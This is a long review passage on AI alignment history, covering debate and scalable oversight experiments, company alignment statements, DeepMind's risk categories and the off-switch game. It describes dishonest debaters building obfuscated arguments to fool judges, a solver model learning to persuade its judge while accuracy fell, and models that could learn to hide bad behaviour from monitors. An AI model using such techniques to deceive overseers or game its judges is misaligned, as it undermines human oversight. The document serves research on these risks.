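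A fair test of debate is hard to design. It needs a question whose right answer the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, a plausible wrong answer, and some fact the judge can check. People also lie differently from machines. In an informal game about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, the honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar and might be easy for an AI.

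In another informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the dishonest expert. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise this, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, which included Irving and Christiano, took up this plan in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the team's goal as finding ways to get correct answers from experts when the people judging those answers are not experts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The judges were paid workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning and had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

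Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the team added rules to stop them:

| What the dishonest debater did | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and drew attention away from weak points | Debaters set out separate claims, and the next round is about one of them |
| Used an ambiguous phrase and later chose the convenient meaning | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement |
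| Made true claims that together were misleading | The opponent can turn the debate to whether the claims support the answer |
| Kept returning to the same question | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement stood in for the copy. If the teammate explained the phrase differently, the opponent could show the judge the inconsistency.

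The rules didn't stop *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

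A judge might learn to distrust that example, since finding factors is known to be hard. But Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a drug is safe. She picks a related claim that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, such as that the body clears the drug within a day. She argues both that the body clears the drug within a day and that the drug is safe if it does. Since the drug isn't safe, at least one of these claims is false, but her opponent doesn't know which. She can split each claim again in the same way. In a version using formal logic, exactly one piece is false however often she splits. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

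The honest debater can only say that an obfuscated argument probably has a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge cannot tell the two cases apart. The physics debaters built obfuscated arguments for every problem they were studying. The team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so it is unclear how well the flaws were hidden.

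Irving had described a simpler form of the problem in his 2019 talk. He imagined Alice claiming that there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he can find black swans, and the judge may not know whether he can. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others had raised the general issue years earlier. Their new finding was that people can often create the problem on purpose in ordinary language.

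This problem greatly reduced what Barnes and Christiano hoped debate could do. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough power to verify. In complexity theory, this shrinks the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with some random checking allowed. Debate could still help people with arguments too long for them to check alone, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano thought such arguments could not justify many important decisions. For example, an engineer may be rightly confident that a beam will hold because she has seen hundreds like it, but be unable to write a proof that a layperson could follow. They thought the same problem might limit amplification, because a human could also divide a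 question into parts that contain a mistake no model can find.

### Making the accuser estimate probabilities

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, with every step simple enough for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because an AI may have a short piece of reasoning that it can check, while the version a person could check is too long to write down.

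*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the debaters' jobs. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If her argument contains a mistake that neither debater can find, Bob can still win by marking several claims as doubtful, because Alice will be unable to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

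However, some correct arguments also lose. Small doubts about many steps add up, as small errors can in amplification, so Bob can defeat a long, correct argument in which every step has to be true. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer could use many separate tests to support the claim that her code works, so that doubt about one test changes little.

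Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that, whether or not the argument is stable, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with comparable computing power. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers later found and corrected. The proofs don't show how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. If few do, the method would be safe but would reject a lot of good work. Theorists are still looking for better rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol that it calls instance-optimal, which in computer science usually means doing about as well as possible on each problem.

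### Experiments with language models

Experiments have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about a long text for one or two turns each, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Researchers later hired half of New York University's debate team. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about that work, judges did significantly better after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The researchers found no such benefit when GPT-4 did the debating.

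In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters that could read a text hidden from the judge. Results that year were more mixed without hidden information. The hidden text matters because debaters can quote it, which gives the judge something solid to rely on. A superhuman AI would be expected to win by reasoning better than the judge, and the judge might be able to check fewer of its claims against a quotation.

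Kenton and colleagues, including Shah, who was by then at Google DeepMind, went further and trained a model by debate. One Gemini model both wrote solutions to maths problems and criticised them. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was right, and its votes set the rewards. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. That solver peaked at 74.7 per cent accuracy, against 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic improved peak accuracy only slightly, but it probably matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

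The benefit depended on limiting the length of criticisms, and limits of up to 150 words worked. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. This counts against the hope that honest debaters will win without help from the rules.

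That judge was an AI, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested people, with 507 participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The results for AI judges were less consistent. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

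These results give only modest support to debate with human judges. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and after the debate they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. Combining several people's votes with different weights raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which fits Irving and Askell's suggestion that teams might judge better than individuals.

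Even a perfect judge would not determine what the debaters are trying to do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can follow the rules, say only true things and still reveal information they should have kept private. For example, a debater checking a company's accounts could harm a customer by choosing true examples that expose the customer's medical bills to everyone who reads the transcript, and the judge would still be right to call the debater honest.

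## What team statements and research reviews took up

By the end of 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a new definition of alignment and three schemes for supervising capable AI. The companies' descriptions of their work and the way reviewers sorted the field's papers show how far these ideas spread. Because a team can change its terminology without changing its research, or the reverse, plans that list a team's tasks and staff are better evidence about its work than mission statements, which companies write for the public.

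### OpenAI's Charter and the plan to ask people what they want

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018, the same month as Christiano's definition. The Charter committed OpenAI to the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It doesn't define alignment or mention how people would supervise such systems. The nearest it gets is a promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. "Value-aligned" here describes a rival organisation, not an AI. OpenAI also wrote that it had spent two years refining this strategy, so the Charter can hardly be a response to Christiano's essay.

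In February 2019, Irving and Askell combined old and new language in OpenAI's notice about *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wrote that the goal was to align advanced AI with human values, which they explained as making sure that AI systems "reliably do things that people want them to do". This explanation sounds like Christiano's definition, but it requires the AI to do what people want, not only to try. An assistant who works hard to book the flight her employer wants but gets the date wrong would meet Christiano's definition but not Irving and Askell's.

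They planned to apply reward modelling, a kind of narrow value learning, to people's answers to questions about what they want. They gave debate and amplification as examples of the same research, and described both as ways to uncover the reasoning behind people's values. They thought this reasoning mattered because people's direct answers are unreliable. For instance, someone may judge an action differently if the question contains the word "morally".

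Irving, who had helped invent debate, was still presenting it as a better way to find out what people value. The information would now come from helping people think instead of watching what they do, but OpenAI still publicly stated the older goal.

### The Reflection team

The 2020 job advertisement *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, which Christiano wrote for OpenAI's Reflection team, used language closer to his own. OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 to customers through an API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Christiano thought an API that was "trying to help the user" would be much better than one trying to predict the next word of text from the internet. Suppose a customer types, "How do I get wine out of a wool carpet?" A model that only predicts text might continue with three more questions about carpets, because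 questions often come in lists, while a model that was trying to help would answer the question.

He also argued that GPT-3 was similar enough to a possible future AGI for the team to work on the main alignment problems directly, without speculative analogies. The team divided its work as follows:

| Share of the work | What the team was doing |
|---|---|
| 20% | Applying basic alignment methods to the API |
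| 60% | Extending existing methods to tasks too hard for people to judge, mainly by training models to summarise more text than the trainers had time to read |
| 20% | Thinking about tasks that nobody knows how to supervise, and running debates between people |

The team was putting most of its effort into scalable oversight, in the project that led to the book summaries. About 70 people outside the team supplied judgements and other input for training. Christiano expected successful ideas to progress from concepts to prototypes and then to products.

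This is much better evidence that the new ideas shaped real work than a mission statement would be. But Reflection had only seven members and was hiring one or two more, so we can infer little from this about OpenAI as a whole. Christiano said the team was a minority of the company's investment in safety and preparedness.

A reader asked whether aligning GPT-3 included finding its most harmful uses and preventing them. Christiano answered that it didn't, because he was talking "somewhat narrowly about intent alignment". That was the Reflection team's purpose, while OpenAI's policy team worked on misuse. If a fraudster gets GPT-3 to write convincing letters to pensioners, the model may be doing just what its operator wants, and Reflection's methods could even make it better at this.

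One commenter doubted that anybody could define "helping" well enough to train a model to do it. He could imagine paying for the best possible text predictor, but not for one that somebody had "muddied" with their own idea of helpfulness. Someone replied that the word is indeed hard to define, but that imitating a person trying to be helpful is still better than imitating a person writing an article for the internet. They added that only a minority of the API's uses called for plain text prediction.

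Yudkowsky had called the team's earlier work, on training GPT-3 with a reward model, directly relevant to real alignment problems. The team quoted this in the advertisement, but added in a comment that he still thought their approach was "pretty doomed". As they understood his objection, they were only moving the most important difficulties into the vague part of their plan.

OpenAI later renamed its Reflection team the Alignment team. The team had already been working on alignment for some time, so the new name is not evidence of new work.

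### What OpenAI meant by "intent" in 2022

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that the company wanted AGI to be "aligned with human values and follow human intent". OpenAI planned to train AI systems on human feedback, train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems, and eventually train AI systems to do alignment research.

OpenAI was already using the first method in its products. It had trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, with about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. People preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger. But Leike and his co-authors expected the method to fall short as models took on tasks too hard for people to judge, such as finding every flaw in a large program.

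For the second part, they named recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification as the kinds of technique they would need, and they based their main direction on recursive reward modelling. Besides the book summaries, they had trained a model to look up quotations on the web so that people could check its factual claims. Another model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read these criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped when a person had deliberately written a plausible but wrong summary. This work closely follows the 2018 proposals, since the assistants are meant to improve human judgement.

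The third part assumes, as Leike had at DeepMind, that judging work is often easier than producing it. If so, AI systems could do most of the research and people could review it. The three listed an objection to their plan, that the least capable model able to help with this research might already be too dangerous to use.

Leike and his co-authors used "intent" more broadly than Christiano had. They divided it into explicit intent, which a person gives in an instruction, and implicit intent, which includes truthfulness, fairness and safety. They also counted InstructGPT's failure to reliably refuse harmful tasks as a sign that it was far from fully aligned. Under Christiano's definition, if the customer is the operator, a model that writes a scam letter on request is trying to do what its operator wants. Calling it misaligned requires either treating someone else, such as OpenAI, as the operator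 or adding a standard that doesn't depend on the operator's wishes. Leike and his co-authors didn't have to choose between these options because they set aside the question of whom AI systems should be aligned to.

The 2022 plan also said that language models come "preloaded" with a lot of information about human values, because they have read the internet. In the value learning literature, the main difficulty had been finding out what people value. Language models learned this partly as a by-product of training to predict text, and the remaining difficulty was getting them to act on what they knew. Soares had pointed out in 2015 that an AI might understand what its makers wanted and still not do it. The plan was mostly to close that gap with a better training signal. It acknowledged that the hardest parts of the problem might lie elsewhere, but held that such a signal would be necessary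 in any case.

### DeepMind's own categories

DeepMind's safety team divided the problem differently, and began before Christiano published his definition. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents. Each world keeps two scores, a reward that the agent sees and a hidden measure of what the researchers wanted. For example, a robot might earn a point for every box it moves, while the hidden score also subtracts points for broken vases. Worlds where the two scores differ test *specification*, and worlds where they match test *robustness* to difficulties such as an adversary or a change in conditions since training.

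The following September, Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a blog whose first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, added a third category. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, a page from a leading machine-learning conference, explains the three in this way:

- *Specification* is defining the purpose of the system.
- *Robustness* is designing the system to withstand disturbances.
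- *Assurance* is monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does, before and during its use.

These categories don't depend on whether the purpose comes from human values or from a user's intentions. A researcher working on inverse reinforcement learning and a researcher working on debate could both say they worked on specification. This may be why people outside the alignment forums readily adopted the scheme. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in a series of briefs explaining AI safety. Researchers within DeepMind didn't all use the same vocabulary either. Only two months after the blog post, Leike and colleagues defined their agent alignment problem by the user's intentions.

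By 2025 the idea of intent was in the centre of DeepMind's published approach. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the ways in which AI could do severe harm into four kinds:

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack a water supply |
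| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives answers that convince its overseers but that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | It overloads a power line that needed repairs |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems cause harm together, and no single one is at fault | Ten fishing companies' systems empty the sea |

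The distinction between misalignment and mistakes resembles the one Shah drew in 2018 between motivation and competence. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. In 2018 Shah similarly expected a well-meaning but incompetent AI to cause mostly small problems.

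Shah and colleagues define misalignment in terms of the developer instead of the operator, so an AI that helps a hacker falls under misuse, whatever it is trying to do for him. They also use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a model with an instinctive bias and one whose training has led it to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Some honest errors therefore count as misalignment, and the boundary that Kosoy found unclear in Christiano's definition still depends on how one defines "knowingly". Shah and colleagues say that their definition covers only part of what other people have called alignment. They class most of the problems Critch and Krueger raised about many people and many AI systems as structural risks, which they also leave out of the plan.

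Their work on misalignment begins with *amplified oversight*, their name for scalable oversight. They see nothing that would stop AI at the human level, so they don't plan to rely on human overseers alone. The developers then use the better oversight to train the model, and look for the kinds of task on which it needs oversight to behave well everywhere.

Shah and colleagues add a second line of defence in case all this fails. They borrow it from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. A bank may trust a clerk and still not let him both approve a payment and send it. Similarly, a developer can limit what a model has access to and use other systems to monitor it. The developer may also have to avoid training the model on the monitor's reports, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up. In 2018, Shah had hoped that an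 AI with good motives would help people correct its mistakes. Shah and colleagues still aim for good motives in the 2025 plan, but they don't rely on them.

### Human values in recent company statements

The older phrase remained in the companies' public writing. Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, uses chess to explain the technical alignment problem. It is easy for a grandmaster to spot a novice's bad moves but very hard for a novice to spot a grandmaster's. If an AI is much more competent than human experts and pursues goals that conflict with "our best interests", the results could be dire.

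The chess comparison is about oversight. The phrase "best interests" is closest to the interests or well-being on Gabriel's list, and is distinct from both values and intent. A single phrase in an introduction is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company could treat oversight as a central difficulty without adopting Christiano's account of what the oversight is for.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more explicit in a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website. He wrote that the main goal of scalable oversight is to get models to understand human values better and behave in accordance with them. He added that aligning language models would take large amounts of high-quality feedback. Kaplan adopted the research programme and its name, and gave it value learning's original goal.

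OpenAI usually mentions human values and human intent together. Its recent job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment*, describes the aim as AI systems that are consistently aligned with human values and robustly follow human intent. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses almost the same pair of phrases and adds that systems should remain controllable and auditable. It applies this to AI capable of improving itself.

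The duties in the advertisement include designing scalable oversight methods, measuring how well models follow human intent and values, training models to know how likely they are to be right, and finding ways to use AI in alignment research. They don't include inferring a complete utility function. "Values" in these statements seems to mean good conduct in general, and "intent" what a person has asked for. The 2022 plan showed that OpenAI also wants its models to refuse some requests, which is probably why it uses both words, though the company doesn't give a reason.

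In another post, OpenAI writes that future AI systems must "continue to hold human values" whether or not they believe people are supervising them. The phrase comes from the value learning tradition, but the concern is the one behind Christiano's definition, that an AI that behaves well only while someone is watching has the wrong motives, even if its record looks good. OpenAI also mentions in the post that when it trains models to pursue goals, other AI systems usually evaluate what they do. AI assistance with judging was only a proposal in 2018 and is now ordinary practice, though the original schemes had AI help a person judge rather than do the judging itself.

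Statements from OpenAI's leadership have become less specific. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says once that OpenAI must continue to do great work on "technical alignment", and doesn't define it by values or by intent. He gives more room to spreading power widely and letting people pursue their own goals. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) calls *Our principles* more political than the 2018 Charter. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "methods that scale" among the company's principles, meaning safety methods that get more effective as models get more capable. This idea is broader than scalable oversight but addresses the same problem.

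### A new definition in an old framework

Reviewers had to decide which papers belonged together, and they had less reason than companies to choose attractive words. Carroll (2018) made an early attempt at this grouping in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, at Berkeley in December, eight months after Christiano's definition. He reported that no agreed definition of AI alignment existed, and offered Christiano's as a simple one that had "gained a decent amount of traction". He noted that, taken literally, it covers nearly all of AI, since most programs are meant to do what somebody wants.

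Having quoted the definition, Carroll went back to the older picture. He limited the survey to methods that fit the model of an AI maximising expected utility, and used "alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably. He then divided the methods into two families:

- Value learning methods try to recover a reward function and then maximise it. They include inverse reinforcement learning and training on human preferences. They also include *inverse reward design*, in which a person writes a reward function for some test situations and the AI treats it as a clue to what the person wants elsewhere.
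- Imitation methods train an AI to act as people would want without ever writing down what they value. Carroll put amplification and debate here.

He saw a trade-off between learning a reward function and imitating people. A learned reward function makes it easy for an AI to outperform people, but the AI may amplify small mistakes in the function into catastrophes. An imitator avoids much of this danger but can't outperform the person it copies without a scheme like amplification or debate. It may also copy the wrong things, as when a household robot learns to crave coffee in the morning because its trainer did.

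Carroll finished by describing every method as a version of the assistance game, in which an AI helps a person whose reward function it doesn't know. This works well for inverse reinforcement learning, where the AI watches the person act and then pursues the reward it has inferred. It works less well for debate. In Carroll's version the AI learns about human values from the judge's verdicts, but Irving and colleagues had designed debate for systems whose only goal is to win. Carroll acknowledged that the assistance game makes strong assumptions about how people behave, and thought amplification and debate depended less on such assumptions. In his survey, a new definition clearly had little effect on the analysis that followed it.

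### The new schemes in a list of proposals

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which he finished in May 2020, has the opposite emphasis. Seven of the eleven proposals are versions of the three oversight schemes. Five use amplification, one uses recursive reward modelling and one uses debate. None of the remaining four aims to infer a complete human utility function either:

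- training an agent in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspecting it
- "microscope AI", in which people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act
- "STEM AI", which works only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics
- reward modelling in one narrow domain.

STEM AI is almost the reverse of value learning, because its safety depends on the model having no representation of people, which makes it less able to trick them. Hubinger points out that such a model couldn't help with alignment research, because it would have no information about the people later systems have to serve. Inverse reinforcement learning appears only as a possible way to give a reward model a better starting point before people correct it.

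Hubinger also changed the questions, asking not only about outer and inner alignment but also whether a leading team could use the training method without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He added these two because doing nothing is perfectly safe but helps nobody. A scheme can do well on one question and badly on another. In recursive reward modelling, for instance, the assistants may come up with ideas no human would have had, which makes the system more useful. But if the assistants have different goals for the final result, they may compete for control of it.

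The count of seven overstates how far the field had moved. Hubinger considered only proposals for building advanced AI with machine learning, which excludes work on different foundations, and several of his entries differ only in how people check the model during training. He chose which version of each proposal to analyze and warned that its inventors might not endorse it. The list shows which ideas people were turning into full proposals by 2020, but not what most researchers were working on.

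### Where Shah put intent alignment

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* links to more than 300 of the roughly 500 articles he considered. Its long section on value learning covers the difficulty of separating people's values from their mistakes, Armstrong's plan for an adequate utility function, and Russell's proposal that an AI should stay uncertain about what people want. Shah also lists practical work on learning from demonstrations, comparisons and instructions, and says he left out many recent papers because the area is so large. Two years after Christiano's definition, researchers were still working on value learning, though much of their work was the narrow kind.

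Shah instead put intent alignment under robustness. A robust system doesn't fail badly in situations its designers hadn't prepared it for. Shah thought it was too much to ask that an AI never make mistakes, since people make them too. He proposed a narrower goal that the AI always try to do what people want, even when it doesn't know how. For example, a hospital robot may deliver the wrong tray in a power cut, but it should still be trying to look after the patient. He added that this goal avoids many of the pitfalls of designing an AI with the right utility function.

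This placement gives the oversight schemes a second use. Ordinary training makes an AI behave well on average, but one serious failure of motive could cause a catastrophe. One proposal is to train an adversary to search for situations in which the AI would deceive people or resist correction, and then train the AI not to. The adversary has to be more capable than the AI, or it will miss some of these situations. Amplification and debate are possible ways to build one. Critics replied that a machine-learning system would never learn the intended idea of corrigibility and that its version would break down in some situations. Shah wasn't persuaded, because the adversary is meant to find those situations.

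In the same part of the review, he explains why *quantilisers*, an older idea, can't serve this purpose. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the best fifth of the actions that some trusted system might take. Carroll had suggested it as a way to make value learning less sensitive to errors. In the worst case, choosing from the best fifth makes a disaster five times as likely, so a 1 per cent risk becomes 5 per cent. Repeating the step raises the upper bound to 25 per cent, then to 125 per cent, which no longer limits the risk. Amplification has to work over many repetitions, so its supporters need a reason to think that errors won't multiply in this way.

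A few months after the review, Shah organised the field differently in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk for an effective altruism audience. He began with the specification problem, named value learning as the main proposed solution, and listed intent alignment as one of its types. He said intent alignment was "somewhat different" from the others, because instead of writing an algorithm that learns values, researchers try to build in the motivation to be helpful. He then presented amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as ways for value learning to go beyond human performance.

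His views had not obviously changed. He used "value learning" in a very wide sense, in which a robot that learns to clean a room has learned a value. He told the audience that "specification learning" might be a better name, but that "value learning" had stuck.

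## Earlier and parallel routes to the same ideas

Several ideas in these plans are older than the 2018 essays. By 2016, researchers were studying how to train AI with scarce human feedback, and how a robot could help someone whose goals it hadn't been given. But Christiano took part in much of this earlier work, so only some of it counts as an independent source of the 2018 ideas.

### Oversight that costs too much

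The term "scalable oversight" was in use two years before the essays. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five practical problems in preventing accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers didn't intend. The paper's example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a phone that someone may have lost. The robot could ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every item it picks up.

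Ideally, developers would reward the robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on visible dirt might sweep the mess under a rug.

The main solution that Amodei and colleagues discussed was *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally but is scored on everything it does. It therefore has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "Is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a detailed inspection. Hiding dirt under a rug would make the answer less reliable, which gives the robot a reason to avoid doing so. As a first experiment, they suggested showing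 an agent its reward in a random 10 per cent of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, to see whether it learned nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time.

In this version of the problem, people can judge the work but can't do it often. The 2018 schemes addressed a harder version, in which people can't judge the work reliably even with plenty of time, as with the thirty-year hospital plan. Amodei and colleagues came closer to the later schemes when they suggested a hierarchy, in which a top-level agent gives jobs to other agents and rewards them for finishing. They noted that these agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent might not serve the human's.

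Christiano contributed to *Concrete Problems* both as one of its six authors and through his blog. The paper's discussion of semi-supervised learning draws heavily on one of his blog essays, and Amodei and colleagues credit the blog as one of the paper's inspirations. Amodei, then at Google, later worked with Christiano at OpenAI on amplification and debate.

Christiano had been developing related designs since at least 2014, when he described *approval-directed agents*. These agents take the action their overseer would rate most highly after long reflection. An AI assistant deciding whether to cancel a meeting, for example, would predict how its user would rate each option. It wouldn't need a utility function covering every possible outcome, but its choices could be no better than the user's judgement, which amplification was meant to improve. Christiano's essay on narrow value learning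 followed in 2015, and he described early versions of amplification on his blog before the 2018 papers. The Alignment Forum essays came late in the development of these ideas.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

A year after *Concrete Problems*, OpenAI and DeepMind tested one way to make human feedback go further. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward function for it. Their method repeats four steps, which in practice run at the same time:

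1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, which produces video clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The agent trains to get more reward from the model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

The reward model scores each moment in a clip and adds up the scores. If two clips have totals *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability *e*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*r*<sub>2</sub></sup>). With totals of 3 and 2, this is about 73 per cent. The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts who will win in a similar way. The researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which lowers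 the prediction to about 71 per cent.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better than the true reward in the driving game Enduro, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat, after less than an hour of feedback |
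| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The agent stayed level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it |

The feedback was cheap, since the 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Shah later argued the same for AI systems in general.

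This experiment led directly to recursive reward modelling, which Leike proposed at DeepMind the following year. The experiment lacked the recursive part, because nobody helped the judges. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were too confusing to compare, so even an old video game could be hard to judge without help. The method also rewards behaviour that looks good to people, whatever the agent is trying to do.

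Christiano led the work, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI and DeepMind reached these ideas without him. But the basic method came from other people. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the approach of Akrour and colleagues, who had published versions of it in 2012 and 2014. The earlier researchers asked people to compare whole attempts at a task instead of short clips, and they worked on much simpler problems, using hand-chosen features of the task. Others had been training agents on human ratings for years. Reward modelling therefore has a better claim to an independent origin than amplification, which Christiano developed himself.

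### Robots that start out unsure what people want

Researchers at Berkeley came close to Christiano's definition of alignment two years before he published it. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, introduced the assistance game. It addressed a flaw in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which could lead a robot to seek its owner's morning coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot has one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This is close to trying to do what the operator wants in Christiano's de dicto sense.

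In an assistance game, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. She therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn. In one of their examples, a woman wants office supplies. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 each of staples and paperclips. Suppose a staple is worth 51 cents to her and a paperclip 49 cents:

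| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, and the robot would overestimate how much she prefers them. By making one of each, she loses 2 cents and gains $4.10 from the robot's better choice. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if nobody is learning from them, so it doesn't allow for this kind of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to go on a map, using 500 random reward functions for each condition. The robot learned more from demonstrations meant to teach than from expert ones.

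Later that year, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human's decision. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

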